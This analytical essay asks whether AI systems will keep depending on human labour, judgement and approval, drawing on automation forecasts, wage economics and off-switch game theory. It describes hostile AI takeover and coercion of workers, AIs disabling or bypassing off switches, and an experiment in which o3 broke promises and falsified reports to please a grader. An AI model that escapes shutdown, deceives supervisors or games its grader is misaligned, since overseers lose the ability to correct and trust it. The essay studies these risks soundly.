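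Binder calculates that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output in a fully automated economy, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. But miners still matter while the work needs them, because a chip factory without quartz produces nothing, however little the quartz costs. Blau's measure of dependence would be based on that lost output rather than the price of the quartz.

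Nobody seems to know how many people the whole chain requires. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions, and she has called for someone to map the chain and count them. It is hard to say where to stop counting, because a reliable figure would have to include the people who make bearings for the power stations and drive lorries to the mines.

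### Self-sufficient AI

This dependence would end if AI became self-sufficient. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defined self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, robots and industry behind them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair their power supply, replace worn-out chips, mine raw materials, build factories and cope with surprises such as a geomagnetic storm.

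The definition of self-sufficient AI depends on what AI systems control as well as what they can do. An AI that could run power stations would not count if people still ran them and it had no robots to send. Cotra accepts this because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to. In January 2026, she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

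In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out three stages on the way. Each depends on how much a sector of the economy would still produce if people stopped working in it.

A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything at all without people. Farming has not reached it. Tractors have made farmers vastly more productive, but if every farmer stopped work, output would still fall by 100 per cent, as it would have in the year 1000. A sector reaches parity when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output, because they hinder production more than they help. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can only slow down a strong chess program.

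The figures below are invented. In each case the sector produces 100 units with people and machines together.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without the machines | Output lost without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy, such as farming today | 0 | 8 | 100% |
| Adequacy | 5 | 30 | 95% |
| Parity | 35 | 30 | 65% |
| Cotra's threshold for "full automation" of AI research | 75 | 10 | 25% |
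| Supremacy | 105 | 5 | −5% |

The share of output lost without people and the share lost without machines can add up to more than 100 per cent, because people and machines make each other more productive. A farm, for example, can lose nearly all its output if it loses either its workers or its machines.

Cotra applies the stages separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from power stations to chip factories. She thought AI research was close to adequacy and might already have reached it, although her best guess was that a company run entirely by AI agents would get stuck within weeks. She expected AI research to reach parity perhaps two years after adequacy, and supremacy a year after that. AI production would follow as the resulting systems learned manual skills and manufacturers built enough robots for them to use.

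### Output loss as a measure of dependence

Cotra devised these stages to make forecasts more precise, but they can also measure dependence. At parity in the table, the sector would lose 65 per cent of its output without people. The remaining 35 per cent is its AI independence, the fraction of its output that AI could still produce without human cooperation. This measure of dependence resembles Blau's gap, except that the second-best option is having no people at all.

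The number is hard to infer from how many tasks machines can do. Suppose robots handle 95 per cent of the tasks in every part of the chain, but the rest are essential and only people can do them. Without people, output is still zero. Binder points out that workers freed from nineteen tasks in twenty could move to the one that still needs people, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of them. He expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. Until they do, AI would depend on people as completely as before, even in an economy twenty times the size.

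Output loss also differs from dependence as Emerson defined it, because it reflects how hard it is to find an alternative but not motivational investment, or how much the party wants the thing. An AI system that did not care whether it was still running next year might lose all its output if people walked out, but threatening to do so would give them no power over it.

The loss also depends on when it is measured. If the chip factories closed, output might hardly change in the first month but be close to zero ten years later. An AI might also lose all output at first and then recover by building robots. Emerson's measure includes the cost of developing an alternative, which a single figure for lost output doesn't show.

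The largest difference is that Cotra removes everyone at once, while Emerson compares particular parties. As with the slave economies in Weber's example, AI production might collapse if it lost all its human electricians but hardly suffer if it lost any hundred of them. Imagining that people vanish also leaves out the pressure to return to work that people who refuse can face, as Weber's slaves did. The output lost if everyone vanished therefore shows how much people could withhold if they all acted together and nobody could force them to work, which is more than any real group could count on.

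### How soon robots could take over

In 2026, Cotra and Lee debated how soon AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra repeated that this was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the edited record of the debate, Lee bases his caution on robots he has reported on. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Driverless cars also took much longer than expected to go from handling 99 per cent of situations correctly to 99.99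 per cent.

Cotra thinks robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor. If so, the rapid progress in other kinds of AI should carry over to robots. Lee allows that the software might be good enough within ten years, but he is less confident about the bodies. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot that has to return to the factory every week to replace a worn-out elbow motor is not much use.

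Binder's evidence makes the hands look like less of an obstacle. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery with such machines. Amputees have farmed and welded with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A sufficiently skilled AI could presumably do as much with similarly simple tools. But these examples don't answer Lee's point about repairs, because people repaired the remote-controlled arms. An AI without people would need robots that could repair one another.

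*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most humanoids could do little useful work, so buyers mainly wanted them for research or publicity. The tightest limit on production is the supply of precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to move a limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, and existing supplies would allow about 500,000 robots a year.

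Denain and Rivière think that if robots become good enough by the end of 2027 for demand to soar, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. At a steady 10 million a year, the first 100 million would take ten years. Binder calculates that output could double every year in a fully automated economy. If it did so starting from 10 million a year, the first 100 million would take less than four years. But Binder's calculation assumes that people are no longer needed, which is what Cotra and Lee disagree about.

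Robots would at first add to the demand for human workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories able to make 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people to build and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run. Cotra similarly suggested that AI systems better than any human expert at computer work could use human labour to build robots, in an interview summarised in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (80,000 Hours, 2026). Within one or two years, those robots could be running the chip factories and gathering raw materials. People would then be helping to build the alternative that ends AI systems' need for human labour. Their position would look strongest shortly before it collapsed, when wages were high and employers were desperate for staff.

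The unwritten knowledge of chip factory workers could slow the automation of their work, but Cotra gives two reasons to think the delay would be short. Automation would be profitable, so companies would train AI systems to do the work. A sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wonders how large the profit would be, since a factory might not run much faster without its staff. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories, because TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects.

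Google's repair system supports Cotra's first reason on a small scale, because it learned from experts and applies some of that knowledge to new machines. But Google owned the machines, kept detailed records and employed people to label the faults. A chip maker's engineers might guard what they know, as the tobacco mechanics did.

Even good robots might leave some work for people. Lee expects companies to use cheap specialised machines, with a person nearby to carry parts and fix breakdowns, because this costs less than a humanoid that can do everything. Machines might then do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and leave the rest to people. Whether that remaining work would still be worth paying people for is a separate economic question. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that a very capable AI would bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Lee doesn't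 rule this out, but thinks it might take decades of research.

The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index makes Cotra's view of the software more plausible. There is no comparable evidence that robots are becoming durable and easy to repair. Lee's fifty-year estimate looks too long if AI also speeds up engineering, but his doubts about repair are a good reason not to treat Cotra's ten-year estimate as settled. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, and Lee would especially watch what the robots cost to buy and repair.

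### People with earpieces

AI might need people only for physical work well before it could do without them. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces, with the AI telling each of them what to do. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, although he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

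Lee disagreed about the number of people needed, which he thought would be in the tens of millions. The remaining jobs would be scattered around the world, up telephone poles and in crawl spaces. If a mine in Chile needed a person for the 1 per cent of the work that its robots could not do, that person would have to be in Chile. And if a thousand people were enough, Lee argued, the AI could use unreliable robots instead and keep repairing them. Cotra had in mind millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the work the robots could not.

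The earpiece would weaken people's position even if Lee is right about the number. A chip engineer who knows her machine's odd settings is hard to replace, but almost anyone nearby could replace a worker who only has to turn the valve the voice describes. The camera would also show whether he had turned it, so his work would be about as easy to supervise as picking cotton. Tens of millions of people could then be indispensable as a group while each had almost no power.

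Cotra argues that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a hostile AI could get by with a few it had coerced and a few who were willing to help, without having to win over or subdue everyone else. If any able-bodied person could do the work, it could choose its helpers from billions.

### Whether an AI could afford to kill everyone

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a highly capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dying in the same second. The AI Impacts post replies that, in an economy like today's, the AI would also destroy itself, because the grid would fail and nobody would be left to make new chips.

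An AI might expect to work out how to run everything itself, but if it had never done so, it would be risking its whole future on untested skills. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI learning to run chip factories and power grids much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It could also try to persuade or enslave the workers it needs, but according to the post, this would be harder than manipulating a small, carefully chosen group because the workers are spread around the world.

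The argument applies only to an AI that cares about the long term. An AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, though it would also have less reason to seek power. The post also acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves.

A reader objected in the comments that the post never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious ways to reduce them, such as stockpiling chips and spare parts or keeping a small number of skilled people alive. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. That seems the right way to read the argument. A far-sighted AI that still depends on people would be unlikely to benefit from their sudden extinction, but this protects people only until the AI has an alternative.

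AI systems' dependence on people protects people only from being killed. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. They might then become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked.

Such an AI would not need to persuade every electrician and miner to support it, since most of them already work without knowing whose computing their electricity powers or whose chips their quartz will go into. Like Weber's invading army, an AI that controlled the companies and governments at the top might leave nearly everyone else in their jobs because it would still need their work.

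## Whether comparative advantage would keep human work worth buying

Electricians and chip engineers have something to withhold from AI because machines can't yet do their jobs. Some economists think people would still find buyers for their work even if machines eventually did every job better than any person, because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less other work than it would for someone else, which can be true even of a worker who is worse at everything.

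Suppose an AI system can produce 100 units of research or 100 repairs per hour of computing, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or 10 repairs per hour.

| | Research per hour | Repairs per hour | Research given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

If the AI does ten repairs itself, it gives up 10 units of research, while a person who does them gives up only 1. If the AI pays the person 5 units of research to do the repairs, it ends up with 5 more units than if it had done them itself, and the person ends up with 4 more than if they had done research.

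The same figures limit what the person can charge. The AI can do ten repairs, an hour's work for the person, in a tenth of a computing hour. If computing costs $1 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour for repairs. An hour of their research would earn at most 1 cent. Switching from research to repairs can therefore raise their income tenfold, but only to $200 at most for a 2,000-hour year. Comparative advantage implies that some human work keeps some value, but as *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, it doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

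### If computing stays scarce

If an hour of computing cost $1,000 instead of $1, the person's hour could be worth up to $100. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) bases his optimism on this kind of scarcity. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals. Smith thinks AI would be in a similar position, since computing will always be limited.

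In Smith's main example, an hour's appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000, and one with a human doctor is worth only $200. But the computing used for the AI's appointment could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering instead. Matching the human doctor's $200 would take a fifth of that computing, which could do $400 worth of engineering. So it makes sense to hire the human, even though the AI is five times better at the job.

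Smith thinks cheaper computing would not change this. More AI would make society richer, and a richer society would want more from AI, so diverting AI from its best uses would mean giving up more and more. If output reached $10 million per person, people might readily pay $2,000 to see a human doctor.

Smith makes an exception for energy. AI needs it, and people need it to live, which isn't true of computing. If energy were the only limit on computing, AI's owners might bid up energy prices until other people could not afford fuel or food. He thinks this is unlikely, because chip factories are difficult and very expensive to build, and because most governments would step in before people starved. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he said it could be read as a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much land and energy.

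### Wages when machines can do every task

Smith's example assumes that engineering stays worth $2,000 however much of it the AI does. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) explains why this could not last. He considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing. He calls some of this work a bottleneck, meaning that without more of it, output can keep growing only if the price of that work soars. Producing energy is a likely example.

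Suppose that engineering and medicine are both bottlenecks, and that AI does all the engineering while people do all the medicine. As computing grows, so does the amount of engineering, but the amount of medicine stays the same. Extra engineering becomes less valuable compared with extra medicine, until it becomes worthwhile to move some of the AI into medicine. From then on, an hour of a human doctor's time is worth only the computing it saves, as in the repair example.

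The economy could grow without more of some other kinds of work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality. People might keep those jobs indefinitely. But they would earn less than the cost of the computing that could replace them, because otherwise someone would automate the work.

Restrepo and Smith also differ on whether the limit on wages would keep rising. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing and wages both settle at fixed levels, while output grows as fast as the supply of computing. In another version, AI also does scientific research, and better technology keeps raising what each unit of computing can produce. The equations imply that production workers' wages also keep rising, though more slowly than output, which partly supports Smith. In both versions, however, workers' share of total income falls towards zero.

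For example, if machines had 99 times as much computing as it would take to replace everyone's work, wages would make up at most 1 per cent of income. That could be some way off. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers, which would equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and an AI may need much less computing than a brain to do a particular job.

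In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that wages could fall well before machines can do everything. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, then suppose that automation moves up the ranking. At first this raises wages, because machines make the economy more productive and people concentrate on what machines can't do. Eventually too many people crowd into too few tasks, and wages fall.

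In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital, such as machines, for each unit of labour. Wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards fall by about 85 per cent, reaching their lowest point when machines can do ten-elevenths of tasks. At that point, each automated task has as much capital as each remaining task has labour, so labour is no longer the scarcer of the two.

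In this example, wages reach their lowest point while machines still cannot do about 9 per cent of tasks. Smith, however, reads Korinek and Suh as saying that wages collapse abruptly, and only when machines take over the last task. More capital would delay the fall. With 100 units of capital for each unit of labour, wages would reach their lowest point when machines could do about 99 per cent of tasks. Wages could rise forever if there were always enough tasks too complex for machines, or might keep growing if society reserved enough jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people.

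Restrepo nevertheless shows that, under his assumptions, total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. Wages could still collapse, because he is comparing them with wages in an economy without any computing. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages similarly fall to what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. People in 2026 earn much of their pay by working with machines, so neither result guarantees that their wages would stay above the pre-AI baseline.

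In his proof, Restrepo imagines that some workers move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the workers need other scarce resources, because they would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks the danger is limited, since AI would help expand the supply of things like energy, and people would earn income from the land they own.

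### Whether a worker is worth the land and energy

Owning land helps only if anyone who wants it has to pay for it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a far more capable AI would have to pay. He was answering the argument that such an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much energy to spare.

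Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but he doesn't give $77 to anyone who asks just because he can. Nor could anyone sell him a biscuit for $77, even if it were worth that much to him, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. The repairer's wage is limited to 10 cents for the same reason.

Yudkowsky adds that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes the workers will continue to exist. Keeping them alive takes land and energy, which the buyer of their work might put to better use. He points out that when Europeans reached the Americas, the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the newcomers than the land.

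Smith concedes much of this by making an exception for energy, so the two disagree less about the economics than about who would be in charge. Smith assumes that people own the AI and that governments can restrain it. Yudkowsky has in mind AI systems that don't care about people at all and are powerful enough to take what they want. We can't use comparative advantage to determine which is more likely.

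### Horses and tractors

Horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plough 1 acre a day or haul a ton of goods 5 miles, and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul a ton 50 miles. In the time it takes to plough an acre, the tractor could haul a ton 10 miles, while the horse could haul it only 5, so a farmer who has both should use the horse for ploughing. But if the tractor's extra 10 miles of haulage earn less than a day's keep for the horse, the farmer is better off without the horse.

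Earlier machines had created work for horses. Daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833, after the railway opened. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Anyone who predicted in 1900 that machines would soon replace horses would have had to explain why a long series of similar predictions had failed.

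Then engines took over nearly all the work of horses and mules. The United States had about 26.5 million of these animals in 1915, 13.9 million in 1940 and 3.1 million in 1960, according to Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*. Csorba (1959) reports in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* that they still did light jobs such as pulling planters and cultivators, mainly on small farms, many of which could not afford a tractor. But about two-thirds of the farms that worked their animals at all in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year, which was far too little work to support 26 million animals.

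Cheaper feed did not save the horses either. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed shelter and the farmer's time. AI might similarly make food and other goods cheaper but still leave many people unable to earn enough to live on.

People also differ from horses in that they can own property and vote, as the economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee emphasise in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* Someone with a share in a data centre could live on its profits even if nobody would pay for their work, and voters could tax those profits and share them out. These are real advantages, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede, in extracts that DeLong (2015) reprints in *Must-Read*, that the ownership of capital has always been very uneven. These advantages also depend on laws that someone has to enforce.

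Horse numbers later recovered, reaching about 9 million in 2003 by one estimate. By then most American horses were kept for riding or as companions, so their numbers depended mainly on how much people liked having them.

### New tasks for people

In 1952 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that machines would replace more and more workers and that new industries could not employ everyone who wanted a job. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain in *The race between machines and humans* that this didn't happen because, as machines took over old tasks, new and more complex ones kept appearing in which people had a comparative advantage. They think this distinguishes people from horses. Smith's examples of jobs that did not exist in 1950 include digital media marketing and dance therapy. *Tasks at Work* (2026) still treats the creation of new tasks for people as a kind of technological change distinct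 from automation.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are made up of old abilities. Prompt engineers, for example, decide what result they want, write an instruction for an AI system, read the output and decide whether to try again. People could do these things long before the job existed. An AI that could do them too, and combine them as well as people do, could take the job as soon as someone invented it.

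New tasks therefore help people as long as people are better than machines at work that nobody has done before. People have been better at such work than every earlier machine, but AGI would change that. Restrepo helped develop the theory of new tasks, but in his 2025 model computing can eventually do every kind of work, so a new task could not raise wages above the cost of the computing needed to do it.

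### Value in trade and bargaining power

In the repair example, any wage between 1 cent and 10 cents an hour leaves both sides better off. Restrepo assumes competitive markets, as do Korinek and Suh. In such markets, the owners of AI bid against one another and push the wage towards 10 cents. A single company that controlled all the AI would need to offer only slightly more than 1 cent.

Suppose the wage is 6 cents an hour. The AI's owner saves 4 cents on each hour of repairs, and the person earns 5 cents more than they could from research. Blau measures dependence by the gap to the second-best option, and by that standard they depend on each other about equally. But those 5 cents are five-sixths of the person's income. If the owner runs ten million machines, each doing $1 worth of research an hour, and a million people stop doing repairs at once, the owner loses only $40,000 an hour out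 of $10 million, or 0.4 per cent.

In 2026, AI systems cannot run without the people who keep the power stations working, whereas the repairer only saves the machines a little time. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) likewise argues that people can add to what AI produces, but too little to keep them as well off as they were before AI.

High wages would not necessarily give people more bargaining power. In Smith's rich society, a doctor might charge $2,000 for an appointment because her patients can easily afford it. If she and all her colleagues walked out, AI could take over their patients with a little engineering. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

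## Needs that come from an AI's goals

Restrepo's workers would not be missed, because computing could produce whatever they had produced. This reasoning holds only if the buyer wants the product and doesn't mind where it comes from. A grandmother who wants her grandson to visit would not accept a more entertaining stranger in his place. If an AI system had goals that only people could satisfy, it might still need people long after it stopped needing their labour.

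### Whether a machine can want something

Emerson's theory covers firms and nations as well as people, so a party's motivational investment, or how much it wants something, doesn't have to be a feeling. The forty-person firm depends on its engineer, though nobody thinks the firm itself feels anxious when she resigns. It wants its payroll system to keep running in the sense that it would spend money and rearrange its staff to make sure the system does.

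Mohseni treats AI systems the same way, using their preferences to summarize what they reliably do, without making claims about their inner states. In this limited sense, an AI wants something if it gives up other things to get it and tries another route when someone blocks the first. A chess program wants to win but doesn't want to stay switched on, because threatening to unplug it would not change its next move.

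However, an AI's behaviour can be misleading about what it wants. An AI might pursue a goal when it writes code but not when it chats. Different goals can also lead to the same behaviour. An AI that aims to help its users will act like one that helps them only to get a high score, until helping no longer scores well.

AI systems need electricians and chip engineers as a means to something else, so a good enough robot would end the need. A goal that refers to people is harder to satisfy without them. Such a goal may still be bad for people, just as a collector's need for butterflies is bad for the butterflies, which end up pinned to a board.

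### Asking before acting

One way to make an AI need people is to give it the aim of doing what they want without telling it what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot with this aim and a person who can switch it off. The paper addresses the worry that an AI with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.

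The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; it can announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or turn the robot off; or it can switch itself off. The robot and the person get the same payoff from the action, and both get zero if the robot doesn't act. The person knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot can only estimate it.

Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (6 minus 4). If the robot waits, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. By Blau's measure, the robot's dependence on her judgement is 4, the difference between waiting for her and its second-best option, acting at once.

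The robot has a reason to leave the switch alone because she presses it only when the action would be bad for her, so she doesn't have to threaten the robot or pay it. If lightning were the only thing that could turn it off, the robot would have no such reason, because lightning would stop good actions as often as bad ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. But the advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. In the table, the values are still 10 and −10, but the person now gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time.

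| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking someone who is never wrong | Asking someone who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

When the robot is 99 per cent sure it is right, it gains only 0.1 by asking someone infallible and loses 0.4 by asking someone who errs one time in twenty. With equal stakes on both sides, asking helps only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery. Only the car knows what it should do, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

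An AI can still need people's advice when the stakes are larger. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, a robot that was 99 per cent sure would expect −0.1 from acting at once and about 8.9 from asking the same fallible person. So an AI might keep consulting people about possible catastrophes after it had stopped asking about hotel bookings, if it recognised which decisions could be catastrophic.

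Designers could try to keep the robot uncertain. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), it needs some uncertainty to leave its switch alone when the person is not fully rational. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. A company selling such robots would therefore be under pressure to let them become confident.

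### Listening without obeying

An AI that wants to learn from people won't necessarily let them decide. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant called Rob that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so Rob is 90 per cent sure she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5.

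That half-point advantage disappears if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. She might lie or not know what she wants, or Rob might mishear her. At 2 per cent, Rob would lose nothing by listening, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Frederick the Great's officials treated his decrees against serfdom in much the same way.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake, provided Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are sensible. But the off-switch proposal was attractive because designers would not have to describe human values correctly in advance. If Rob's obedience depends on its initial beliefs about those values, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

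Even an AI that shares a person's aims and trusts her judgement may do better by sometimes bypassing her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who asks an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

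| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs the old system | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the AI always asks, she has to answer without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse if she has the old system and agree if she has the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The AI can do better by asking only about code for the new system. It runs code for the old system without asking, because that loses 1 at worst. She then knows that any question concerns code for the new system, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

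Garber and colleagues also proved that an AI that knows everything the person knows never needs to ask. Telling an AI less or telling people more can still make it ask less often, although the first result seems to suggest the opposite. These results assume that asking has no drawbacks of its own, such as delay. A very fast AI that had to wait overnight for an answer would have another reason not to ask.

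### Once the AI has its answer

In the original game, the AI can learn what the person wants only by letting her use the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide for itself. Critics at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed this into an objection they call the problem of fully updated deference.

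*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, illustrates the dispute with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. While it doesn't know the colour, it has a reason to keep people around. Then it asks them, they say red, and it kills them all and starts making red paperclips. It no longer needed people once it knew the colour, even though its goal still referred to them.

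The objection also applies to less strange goals. Any method of working out what people want will settle on some answer once the AI has all the evidence it can get. If that answer is wrong, people will want to correct it. An AI that foresees this answer has a reason to protect itself from them now, so that it can act on the answer later.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped write the off-switch paper, replied that the AI should start by considering a very wide range of things people might want and narrow them down gradually. It could become certain that people wanted something as bad as the paperclips only if its designers had ruled out everything better at the start. While it was still unsure, it would be cautious and ask permission. If it eventually got human wishes slightly wrong and gave people 99.9 per cent of what a perfect AI would have, they would probably still be far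 better off than without it.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops asking when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth the trouble, even if it is still uncertain. He also thinks nobody knows how to write a learning rule that would end up anywhere near what people want. The blog post concludes that the two men disagree about whether an AI could reach a wrong view of human wishes that nothing could correct.

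They disagree much less about whether the AI's need for information will last. Russell said that an AI already certain of what a person will decide is indifferent between asking and acting. So on both accounts the need can end, and what happens to people afterwards depends on what the AI has learned to aim at. If Russell is right, people do well because the AI knows what they want and does it, but they could no longer protect themselves by refusing to answer its questions.

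People keep producing new information about what they want, because their tastes change and new choices come up, but they would find it hard to withhold that information. The tobacco mechanics kept their power by never explaining a repair, whereas people show what they want every time they buy something or complain. An AI could learn a great deal by watching them, and perhaps enough from a few thousand. Neth also mentions the danger that an AI might change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

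### Approval from people or from a grader

In the federal agency Blau studied, some of the ablest agents gave up working time to help colleagues in return for their respect. An AI that wanted people's approval might serve them for the same reason. Approval has an advantage over information as something to offer the AI, because people can give it for one piece of work and withhold it for the next.

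Training already rewards AI systems with something like approval. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model may learn to pursue what its developers intended or to pursue high scores from the grader. Nobody can tell which from its behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

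Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each authority favored, so they gave the models no AI to imitate.

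Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
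|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was very honest when it believed honesty would score well. Someone who saw it only under those conditions would probably have thought it trustworthy. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also tested which authority the model followed when the grader's preference conflicted with another authority's on trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 kinds of task, the model's tendency to follow the grader over each of them grew during training, while its preferences among the other three changed much less. The later versions had therefore not become more obedient to authority in general.

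This is fairly good evidence that training for approval can make a model value the grading signal above the people that signal is supposed to represent. But it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend was weak on some of them. Training a model on false documents might also change it in ways the researchers did not intend. To check their method, they trained versions of another model to please users, leadership or the grader, and the method usually identified which of the three a version had been trained to please. So a model can learn to favour what people want, at least superficially, but the version trained to please users learned to do so least well.

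In Emerson's terms, a model that values the grader's judgement depends on the grader. This dependence gives people power over the model only if they control the grader, and they lose that power if the model can take control of it. Blau's point that forced approval loses its value applies only to someone who wants the approval to be sincere, so an AI that wanted high scores would lose nothing by forging them.

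Some AI systems might also seek approval only as a means, for example to stop their developers from retraining them. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a system has no reason to please its graders once they can no longer affect anything it cares about. An engineer might similarly be polite to her manager only until she has a reference and a new job. Their experiment can't distinguish such a system from one that wants approval for its own sake, because the two look the same while someone is still grading.

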